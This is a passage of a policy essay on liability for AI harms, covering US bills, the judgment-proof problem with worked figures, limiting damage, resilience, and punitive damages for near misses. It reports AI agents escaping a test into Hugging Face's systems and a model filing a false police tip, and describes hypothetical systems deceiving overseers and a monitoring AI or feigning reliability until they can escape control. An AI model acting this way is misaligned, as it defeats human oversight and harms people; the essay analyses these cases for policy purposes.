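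Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the draft would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, Hugging Face wouldn't have to show what OpenAI should have done differently. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. They need the help most because they have no contract with the developer. Business customers have one, but Dickinson Wright warns that a large AI provider has rewritten its terms to make those customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes.

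Both bills would fill gaps in current law, in different ways. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable. The false murder tip comes close to his example. Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" to give the police information while knowing it to be false, and a Claude model isn't a person. The Hawley–Murphy bill wouldn't help there, because it deals with hacking and the model only filled in a public form. Strict liability might help, but the police would still have to show a loss.

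Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists both among the proposals likely to come before the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. But Trump can veto any bill, and his administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules.

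Liability also competes with other proposals. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names safety standards, independent evaluation, compulsory incident reporting and transparency rules as the leading ones, and says there is no consensus yet on which could pass. Most of these would regulate AI before it causes harm. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because several states had passed their own.

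### How well severity explains the differences

| Case | Harm | Payments | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Undisclosed settlement | Testing suspended in Arizona; probation for the test driver; no charges against Uber |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | Reportedly $8–12 million to the victim; about $2.1 million in fines | Driverless permits suspended; chief executive resigned; robotaxi business later closed |
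| Tesla, 2019 crash | One death and one serious injury | $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, upheld by the trial judge | The driver settled separately |
| Character.AI, from 2024 | Suicides and self-harm by minors; cause disputed | Undisclosed settlements | Limits on use by minors; GUARD Act passed by a Senate committee |
| OpenAI's chatbot, from 2025 | Several suicides; cause disputed | Families' claims, which OpenAI contests | Parental controls; lawsuit by eight states |
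| Break-ins, 2026 | No known deaths or injuries | No FTC penalty by early November | Model release held back; FTC and criminal investigations; state lawsuits; two liability bills |

Where the sums are public, compensation rises roughly with the harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. Cruise reportedly paid millions for a serious injury, and the Miami jury valued a death and an injury at $129 million.

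Other responses follow severity much less closely. Cruise paid the fines and had the more public downfall, even though its car killed nobody and Uber's did. The break-ins injured nobody, yet two senators announced a bill with criminal penalties within about ten weeks of OpenAI's admission. By contrast, the GUARD Act came more than 18 months after Setzer's death and a year after his mother sued.

Concealment explains much of Cruise's punishment. All three fines were for what the company told officials, though together they came to only about a fifth of what it reportedly paid the victim. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, but the cause of that is less clear. When California suspended the permits, officials had also learned that the car had dragged an injured woman along the road, and they might have suspended them even if Cruise had disclosed this on the first day. The misleading account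 probably made the response harsher, but nobody can say by how much.

The Tesla case involved a dispute about evidence too. The victims' lawyers accused the company of withholding crash data, which their expert recovered from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't hidden anything on purpose. The dispute may have increased the punitive award, but the jury didn't have to give its reasons. Delay clearly mattered to the Philadelphia police, who called the time Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable", although the tip had almost no effect. But concealment can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack in the same month, and that attack still became a main subject of the Senate hearing.

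An identifiable victim seems to help a bill advance. Bereaved parents attended the committee vote on the GUARD Act, and no senator on the committee opposed the bill. Crowell & Moring's November survey mentions no vote on either liability bill. But Herzberg was just as identifiable, and Congress passed no self-driving law after her death. The break-ins attracted attention without an identifiable victim.

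Clear attribution may have mattered more for the break-ins. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it disputes that ChatGPT caused anyone's suicide. The RubyGems attack in May was also disruptive, but nobody could treat it as an AI failure until researchers linked it to OpenAI's agents. Cruise is the exception, because it lost its permits even though a human driver caused the first collision.

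Surprise may also have contributed. The head of Hugging Face called the attack "possibly the first of its kind". But Herzberg's death was also the first of its kind, and it led to a suspension in one state but no federal law.

Congress seems to have reacted mainly to harm that hasn't happened yet, such as Hawley's examples of a closed emergency room and a bank whose customers couldn't get their money. Severity explains this reaction to the break-ins quite well if it includes what similar agents might do next time. But almost any failure can suggest a worse one, so severity defined this way could explain a strong reaction to almost any failure.

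The break-ins probably sped up plans that some legislators already had. Hawley had sponsored the AI LEAD Act a year before the hearing. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on AI agents on the day of OpenAI's admission and cited the attack, but he had published a draft three weeks earlier. An election was also coming, and in one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

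Six cases are too few to separate this many influences, especially as several usually occur together. These cases are also well known because people responded to them. A fair test would start from a full list of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, and include the ones that led to no lawsuit, fine or bill. Still, Cruise and the break-ins show that regulators and legislators don't always respond more strongly when the harm is greater. None of the six cases came close to killing hundreds of people, so they can't show how anyone would respond to an AI failure that did.

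## Harm too large for anyone to pay

None of the companies in those cases went bankrupt over what it owed its victims. A much larger failure could leave a developer owing far more than it has. If it owes $10 trillion and can pay only $100 billion, the victims go without 99% of their compensation. The limit on what it can pay also affects how the developer behaves beforehand, because it would lose no more money in a $10 trillion disaster than in a $100 billion one.

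Economists call people or companies judgment-proof if they can't pay everything a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident. That person has no more to lose than if the accident would cost $30,000. Shavell's examples of accidents that could cost more than a company is worth include hotel fires, oil spills and drugs with harmful side effects.

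A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile and be too careless in carrying them out. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company might not have built the plant if it had to pay for the whole loss, and once the plant is running, it may spend too little on safety.

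In the simplest version of his model, a company is liable for all the harm it causes and cares only about average costs. If the harm is more than the company can pay, the costs are:

- cost to society = cost of care + (probability of an accident × harm)
- cost to the company = cost of care + (probability of an accident × what the company can pay)

The best level of care minimises the cost to society, but a company will choose the level that minimises its own cost. The less it can pay, the less care it takes, and a company with very few assets takes none.

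### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion and victims always sue and win. Each year the developer runs a 5% risk of a $1 billion failure and a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion one.

| Failure | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm | Most the developer can pay | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | $1 billion | $50 million |
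| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Both | | | $10.05 billion | | $150 million |

The developer's expected liability is about 1.5% of the expected harm. Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve both risks. It would prevent about $5 billion of expected harm, five times its cost, but save the developer only $75 million. A developer that considered only its own costs would reject it. Higher damages for the catastrophe wouldn't change that decision, because the developer could still pay only $100 billion.

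The developer may also choose the wrong precautions. The $1 billion failure accounts for half a percent of the expected harm but a third of the expected liability. Suppose the developer could, for the same price, either eliminate that failure or cut the risk of the catastrophe by 40%. Eliminating the failure would reduce its expected liability by $50 million a year, while making the catastrophe less likely would reduce it by $40 million. The developer would therefore choose to eliminate the failure, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year instead of $4 billion.

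The developer might even release a product that nobody should release. If it earned $1 billion a year, the developer would expect to gain $850 million, while society as a whole would lose about $9 billion.

These figures all assume strict liability. Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability its care only makes a payment less likely. If courts regarded the $1 billion precaution as reasonable care, taking it would save the developer the whole $150 million instead of half, which is still far less than the precaution costs. The precaution would be worth its cost only if the developer had at least $1.95 trillion to lose under strict liability, or $950 billion under negligence.

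This counts against proposals for strict liability, such as Lori Trahan's draft bill. But it holds only if courts can identify afterwards which precaution the developer should have taken. A negligence rule also does less than strict liability to discourage dangerous products, since a careful developer pays nothing for the harm they still cause.

### What AI developers could afford

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether the leading AI companies could absorb a bill of about $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company, so it isn't an estimate of how much damage an AI system could do. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company didn't fund the research.

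Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay, since each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Small start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Their annualised revenues (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) were about $30 million and $100 million, and most of their value lay in software and staff, which victims can't easily turn into money. The staff could leave, especially in California, where contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor are void.

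OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were harder to judge. OpenAI had reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024, but investors valued it at $300 billion. After a disaster, its investors might have put in more money or rushed to sell. Anthropic was in a similar position, with annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. Trout thought xAI was better placed than its revenue of about $100 million suggested, partly because Elon Musk, then worth around $374 billion, backed it. But Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to spend it on them, because shareholders don't normally owe a company's debts.

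Trout warned that the start-ups' finances were volatile, and expected each to end up either far short of such a bill or well able to pay it. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, could also raise money through a stock-market listing. But a valuation isn't cash, and it could collapse after a disaster.

Selling all of OpenAI at its 2025 valuation of $300 billion would cover 3% of a $10 trillion loss. In the worked example, a developer with $300 billion to lose would have an expected liability of $350 million a year. The precaution would save the developer $175 million under strict liability and the full $350 million under negligence, so it would still not spend $1 billion on the precaution under either rule.

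Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main reason AI developers take too little care, which surprised him because he had earlier argued that it was. He now gives more weight to the race for market share. He thinks Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. He also cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey supports his view that developers neglect safety, but it can't show whether competition or judgment-proofness is the cause.

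Trout's conclusion also depends on the size of the damages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) had already described an "extreme judgment-proof problem" for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Most large developers could pay $20 billion, but none could pay $10 trillion, so a developer's inability to pay can matter little for ordinary failures and a great deal for catastrophes.

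### Whether the fear of ruin is enough

One objection is that fear of bankruptcy may make a company careful enough, even if it could never pay the last $9.9 trillion, because nobody who runs a company wants to destroy it. The simple model also understates what owners would lose, because it counts only the company's assets. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, point out that owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. In their model, a company that is more likely to go bankrupt from an accident than from poor profits can take more care than society would want.

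The same model predicts the opposite for a company whose main danger is poor profits. Spending on safety makes that kind of bankruptcy more likely, so the company takes even less care than the simple model predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, because they lose money and their investors may leave if a competitor gets ahead. In the worked example, the precaution lowers the yearly chance of a ruinous accident from 0.1% to 0.05%. If its cost or delay raised the chance of losing to a competitor by 0.1 percentage points, a developer that cared only about survival would skip it.

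Fear of bankruptcy also gives a developer no incentive to reduce the damage from a disaster if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. Suppose a safeguard left the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% but cut the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. It would prevent $9 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

Owners may not expect to be ruined. Trout notes that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and a company that expects a rescue has less to lose.

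Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe. They could go to prison, if prosecutors could prove the necessary state of mind, or they could die in the disaster themselves. But fear of a catastrophe hasn't stopped them from building more powerful systems. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Somebody who believes this may still build AI, for example because he expects competitors to build it less safely.

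### When victims can't collect or sue

The worked example assumes that victims can collect everything the developer has, but in practice they may get much less. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. A corporate group can therefore put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but victims can't count on it. There is evidence that these incentives affect companies, since Trout reports that studies of environmental damage strongly support the theory.

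Bankruptcy can reduce the payment further. Lenders who hold a company's property as security can generally claim its value before accident victims get anything. If the developer had borrowed $60 billion against its $100 billion in assets, only $40 billion would remain for the victims and other creditors. The owners would also have only $40 billion of their own to lose, and the developer's expected liability would fall from $150 million a year to $90 million.

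Even a rich developer pays nothing if nobody can connect it to the harm. If terrorists used an AI model to help design a virus, investigators might find the laboratory but never learn which model was involved. Economists had often used the same terms for companies that can't pay and companies that are never caught, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.

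Higher damages can make up for failures that victims can't trace to the developer, but only if the developer can pay them. If victims can trace one failure in four, a court can multiply the damages for the $1 billion failure by four, which brings the expected liability back up to $50 million. For the catastrophe, the same multiplier gives damages of $40 trillion, which the developer can't pay. Its expected liability for the catastrophe therefore falls from $100 million to $25 million, and no award can raise it.

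A still larger disaster could make lawsuits impossible, because they require a working court, surviving evidence, a defendant and somebody to bring the claim. Trout notes that few if any parties would be left to answer for an existential catastrophe, and that governments couldn't pay for one either. A developer whose AI system killed everyone would owe nothing in practice, so its expected liability for human extinction is zero, however likely extinction is. The developer in the worked example would pay all of a $1 billion loss, 1% of a $10 trillion loss and nothing for human extinction.

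### Choosing between liability and regulation

Lawmakers can also use advance regulation, which doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay or sue after a disaster. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the party that does the harm could pay for it;
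- whether that party might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

He concludes that liability should deal with most ordinary accidents, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment also need direct rules. For the most capable AI systems, some of his conditions favor liability and others favor direct rules.

The best argument for liability is that developers know far more than officials about how they trained and tested their models. A regulator that misunderstands the risk may require a useless test and overlook a necessary one. Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that a regulator's lack of knowledge prevents regulation alone from reducing risk by the right amount. But developers may not know much about the largest risks either. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a 0.1%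 chance of one. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating these risks, as Ramakrishnan argued, but regulators could require them to investigate.

A large developer, at least, can pay for a failure that costs up to a few billion dollars, which is a reason to rely on liability for such failures. The harm from a catastrophe would be too large for anyone to pay, which is a strong reason to rely on regulation instead.

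A company's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends more on the kind of failure than on its size. When a company's own agent deletes a hospital's records, the logs may identify the company. A stolen model may leave no such evidence. It took independent researchers to link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. Regulation works better than lawsuits for harms that are hard to trace, because an inspector can check a developer's security before any harm occurs.

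Liability is usually cheaper to run, since courts act only when somebody sues, while a government has to pay its inspectors even in years without accidents. This is a good reason to rely on liability for the thousands of businesses that use AI in ordinary ways. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the risk. In the worked example, an agency costing $100 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced expected harm by 1%, not counting developers' compliance costs.

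The case for regulating catastrophic risks is therefore strong, but regulators' ignorance is a reason to keep liability too. Shavell likewise finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. In the worked example, a regulator could require the $1 billion precaution, and the developer would remain liable for any harm that still occurred.

Even this combination wouldn't keep every dangerous product off the market because, as Shavell points out, a company that follows safety rules doesn't have to pay for the expected harm that remains. With the precaution, the developer would still cause about $5 billion of expected harm a year and expect to pay $75 million of it. If its product earned $2 billion a year before the cost of the precaution, the developer would release it, and society would lose about $4 billion. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to ban the product or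 make the developer bear more of the cost in advance, for example by requiring insurance or minimum assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can shut out companies whose activities would be worthwhile.

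## Keeping AI failures small enough for liability to work

In the worked example, the worst failure would cost a hundred times what the developer can pay. Insurance or extra capital could close only a small part of that gap. The other option is to limit the damage a failure can do. If the developer's assets could cover any damage its AI systems might cause, the prospect of lawsuits would give it a much stronger reason to be careful.

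People usually want to limit the damage from AI failures for safety, but the size of the damage also determines whether a court can hold anybody responsible afterwards. No author seems to have made this second argument in full, though one can piece it together from Weil's and Trout's work on liability and the literature on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

### What a lawsuit needs

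Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that liability may be one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm, because it gives companies a financial reason to build protections before they release a powerful system. The less a company expects to pay, the weaker this incentive is. A developer will have to pay compensation only if victims or their relatives can sue, a court can hear the case, someone can trace the harm to the developer, and the developer has the money.

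A large enough disaster can remove any of these conditions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if nobody can bring a lawsuit over it or collect a judgment. His definition includes a disaster that kills a million people, because the developer couldn't pay the damages even if the courts were still working. Evidence may be missing too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that many developers reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability easily.

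The argument then runs as follows:

1. The threat of a lawsuit affects a developer's decisions only through what the developer expects to pay.
2. The developer pays in full only if victims, a court, evidence and enough money all remain after the failure.
3. Once a failure is severe enough to bankrupt the developer or prevent a lawsuit, making it worse adds nothing to what the developer expects to pay.
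4. Liability can therefore deter the worst failures properly only if something else keeps them below that level.

A failure below that level is survivable, meaning a court can still decide the victims' claims and the developer can still pay them. The developer usually runs out of money before the courts stop working, so in practice the level depends mostly on how much the developer can pay.

Insurers have long worked with a similar idea. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses a list of criteria for insurable risks, associated with a 1982 work by Berliner, which includes a limit on the maximum loss. Weil addresses the same problem differently in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He would make developers pay heavily for near misses, which would charge them for the catastrophe in advance without directly limiting its size.

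### The worked example with a smaller catastrophe

Suppose safeguards limited the damage from the catastrophic failure to $50 billion, but left its probability at 0.1% a year and didn't change the $1 billion failure.

| | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the catastrophic failure | $10 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected harm per year, both failures | $10.05 billion | $100 million |
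| Developer's expected liability per year | $150 million | $100 million |
| Share of the expected harm it pays for | 1.5% | 100% |

With the limit, strict liability makes the developer's best choice the best one for society too. The developer would be right to refuse the $1 billion precaution that halves both risks, because it would now prevent only $50 million of expected harm a year. If somebody found a way to do the same for $30 million, the developer would buy it without a regulator's order, because it would save $50 million in expected damages.

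But the developer has little reason to adopt the limit. The limit reduces expected harm by $9.95 billion a year but reduces the developer's expected liability by only $50 million. If the safeguards cost $500 million a year, society would gain nearly twenty times their cost, yet a developer that considered only its own costs wouldn't pay for them. Liability works well once the limit exists, but a regulator would probably have to require the limit because liability can't be relied on to make developers adopt it.

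The right limit also depends on the developer. A start-up with $50 million would need a limit a thousand times lower, or insurance to cover the difference. A failure the developer can pay for can still be terrible. If courts valued each death at $10 million, a failure that killed 5,000 people would lead to $50 billion in damages. The families could sue and collect, but that wouldn't make the deaths acceptable.

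### Measures that limit the damage

A test that reveals the hospital agent's tendency to delete records makes a deletion less likely, while a backup only reduces the harm from a deletion.

Staged release, or giving a new system to a few users first, also limits the cost of a failure. If a thousand hospitals install the agent on the same day and a flaw closes them all, the loss is $50 billion, at $50 million each. If ten hospitals try it first, the same flaw costs $500 million. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without staging it. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. Staging helps only if the flaw appears before the next stage, so it wouldn't catch an agent that starts deleting records after a year.

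Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach. An agent with access to only one hospital can't close a thousand hospitals unless it finds a way around its restrictions. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions in July 2026, when they got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

If an agent deletes another hospital's records every hour and somebody halts it after three hours, the loss is $150 million. Halting the agent may also force hospitals that rely on it to close, unless they can go back to paper or switch to another supplier's system. Using several suppliers also limits how many hospitals a single flaw can close. A good backup might shorten each closure from two days to two hours, which would cut the loss to about $2 million per hospital, but only if the agent can't delete the backup as well.

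Records preserve the evidence a court needs, though they don't reduce the damage. Kierans and colleagues propose fuller safety documentation for AI developers, based on liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Some records should be out of reach of both the agent and the developer, since either might try to hide what happened.

Nobody has a reliable way to show that these measures together would limit the damage to $50 billion. Weil says in *Your AI Breaks It?* that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a system is likely to cause before setting insurance requirements, and that the estimate would probably require advances in testing AI models. Regulators would need the same estimate to limit the damage.

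### How bank regulators tried to make failure survivable

If a thousand hospitals run on one developer's agent, a judgment that bankrupts the developer might also close the hospitals, so the government would be tempted to rescue the developer. The prospect of a rescue can cause carelessness, which Trout calls "charity hazard."

Governments faced this problem with banks in 2008. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, panic spread through global financial markets, and governments used public money to rescue other large banks. They then wrote bank resolution rules, which aim to let a large bank fail while its essential services continue and its investors bear the losses.

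Two of these rules have possible equivalents for AI. Large banks must write a "living will", a plan for closing or restructuring the bank without causing a wider panic. The largest must also have enough loss-absorbing capital, meaning shares and bonds whose owners know they may lose their money. If a bank fails, officials can wipe out the shareholders over a weekend and cancel the bonds or turn them into new shares, so the bank reopens on Monday with less debt. Since 2022, the international standard has required most of the largest banks to have such capital worth at least 18% of their assets, adjusted for risk. An AI developer could name in its living will who would keep the hospitals' agent running after a bankruptcy, and its loss-absorbing bonds could pay victims.

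The rules had a serious test in March 2023, with mixed results. Silicon Valley Bank, a large American bank, collapsed in about two days. It was too small for the strictest rules, including the one on loss-absorbing bonds. Regulators didn't rescue its shareholders, but they feared a wider panic and protected all its depositors, including those with far more than the insured limit of $250,000. They did the same at Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. They later charged other banks about $16 billion to cover the cost of protecting deposits above the limit at both banks.

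Credit Suisse was large enough for the full rules, and it had a resolution plan and the required capital. But when it came close to failing nine days later, the Swiss government didn't use the plan and instead arranged a takeover by a rival, UBS, backed by public guarantees. The finance minister said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while the owners of one class of bonds lost about 16 billion, although bondholders normally get paid before shareholders. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that cancelling those bonds had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

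Investors bore large losses in both cases, which is better than a full rescue. But officials improvised when they feared a panic, and a developer that expects them to improvise again won't take a living will very seriously.

A bank mostly loses money that it has lent or invested, so its losses depend somewhat on its size, and a cushion of 18% can cover a great deal. But the harm an AI system does to outsiders doesn't depend on the developer's size in this way. Loss-absorbing capital would help victims of a $50 billion failure but make little difference to victims of a $10 trillion one.

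### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Developers can't limit every harm. A model may help somebody design a virus in a few conversations, and the death toll then depends on how quickly doctors detect the outbreak and get a vaccine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like earlier technologies, will spread gradually and remain under human control. They think governments should focus mainly on resilience, including defences such as early detection and vaccines. They want governments to act before harm occurs, so that a shock such as the theft of a model is less likely to cause harm and any harm it does cause is smaller.

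One argument for limiting the damage an AI can do is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have exact odds, but AI forecasters have neither. Vaccines and backups are useful even when nobody knows how likely an infection or a disk failure is. Limits on damage are useful in a similar way, because they make it possible to rely on strict liability, which courts can apply without knowing how likely the harm was.

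They also argue against nonproliferation policies, which try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing their weights. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. Relying on a few models would also expose everyone to the same weaknesses, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

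Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They think the first three would help however AI develops:

- protecting institutions such as the free press;
- building up research, transparency and technical expertise in government;
- practical defences such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes encouraging competition and the open release of models, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI system harder to control. Open release also makes liability harder to apply, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies or record how people use them.

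*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, draws on the history of computer security. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders succeeded by paying people to report flaws, improving software and patching it faster, without restricting access to computers. To guard against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. The computer-security example is good evidence that societies can recover from attacks that cost billions of dollars, but little evidence about whether they could recover from one that costs trillions.

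People can support resilience without agreeing that AI is a normal technology. The critical essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because defences have to keep up with attackers. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life, so AI's value to a country will depend on how much benefit remains after the damage they cause.

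It is less clear who should pay for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience costs AI companies nothing. But if the public buys the backup that cuts a hospital's loss from $50 million to $2 million, the developer owes $48 million less without having done anything. Governments could charge developers for part of the work, but they would still have to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record here, because resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

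### Whether smaller failures would make developers careless

A developer that expects its failures to cost little may take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously. Later research on seat belts has mostly found that any such effect is too small to cancel the belts' benefit, though AI companies may behave differently.

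If damage were reliably limited to $50 billion, some extra risk would be tolerable. The failure would have to become 200 times more likely, rising from 0.1% to 20% a year, before its expected harm matched that of the original $10 trillion failure, and the developer would face bills large enough to discourage that. The greater danger is that the limit fails. If the developer becomes less careful and the failure becomes ten times more likely, at 1% a year, and the limit fails one time in ten, the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is back to 0.1% a year, and the developer still couldn't pay for it. Regulators would therefore need to keep the rules that make failures less likely, and test the backups and barriers instead of assuming they work.

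### Large failures that look different from small ones

Developers who pay for small failures learn to prevent small failures. After the hospital case, a developer might add a check on deletions, which would not stop thieves from copying its model. Weil accepts that the cheapest ways of reducing ordinary harms might not reduce the risk of catastrophe as much, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Trout is also fairly hopeful, because work on large but survivable catastrophes should reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two share causes.

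Nobody knows how far the safeguards that prevent small AI failures also prevent large ones. Some safeguards, such as a reliable way to halt a system, should help with many kinds of failure, while others are specific to one. Regulators therefore can't infer from a good record on small failures that safeguards against large ones will work, and would have to test those safeguards directly.

A more capable AI system might also behave well until it could do great harm. Weil describes a system that pretends to serve its users until it has a chance to escape human control. Staged release would offer little protection, because such a system would pass every stage, and there might be no small failures to learn from.

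Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, AI can help detect deception, and many defences lie outside the system, such as a bank's controls on large payments. They also say that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero.

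Proving reliability doesn't answer the objection, because a system waiting for a chance to do harm would seem reliable until it got one. Defences outside the system are a better answer, since a system without access to a hospital's backups can't delete them, whatever it intends. But these defences help only while the system can't get around them, and the Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can already get around some.

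Resilience could also become an excuse for neglecting prevention, because a government that has paid for backups and vaccines may feel that it has dealt with the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose many preventive restrictions because they think these would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and that a country relying on them would suffer more when they failed. This is a strong argument for investing in resilience but a weaker one for giving up the restrictions, since defenders could use those months to prepare, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge about evaluations before release. The argument also assumes that there will be survivors. Resilience can make extinction less likely by keeping smaller disasters from escalating, but nobody could recover from extinction itself.

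## Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Some disasters will remain too large for any developer to pay for, whatever limits regulators set. A court can't collect the money afterwards, but it could charge the developer earlier, when a smaller failure reveals the danger. Weil (2024) proposed using punitive damages to do this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If an AI system does harm that its developer can pay for, and the incident suggests that a catastrophe could easily have followed, the developer would pay for both the harm and the catastrophe it had risked.

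Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people at a cost of $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, which Weil would add as punitive damages, giving each victim another $20 million.

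He reasons that the company was lucky. It presumably believed the system would behave honestly, or it wouldn't have released the system. Since it was wrong about that, it had no good reason to believe the dishonesty would do limited damage.

Weil's near misses are failures that did some harm and could have done vastly more. The proposal requires a victim, so it wouldn't apply when a technician stops the hospital agent before it deletes anything.

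### What the award depends on

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil multiplies three quantities to find what each victim should receive:

punitive damages = uncollectible risk × victim's share × relative elasticity

The uncollectible risk is the expected harm from disasters too large for the developer to pay for. Jurors would have to estimate it as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system, based on what the developer knew or should have known. Weil suggests that specialists list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that it is capable of each one and the chance that it would do it if it could. In the worked example, the 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe might combine a 10% chance that the system is capable of causing it with a 1% chance that it would if it could. The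 total across scenarios is a minimum, because the specialists may have missed some.

The victim's share is that person's compensation divided by all the payable harm expected from the developer's conduct.

Elasticity measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. If precautions that halve the small harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. In the clinical trial, better methods of detecting deception might well reduce both dangers. If the system had instead injured patients because its list of drug doses was out of date, a new list would prevent the injuries but do little to prevent a catastrophe, so those patients should receive much less in punitive damages.

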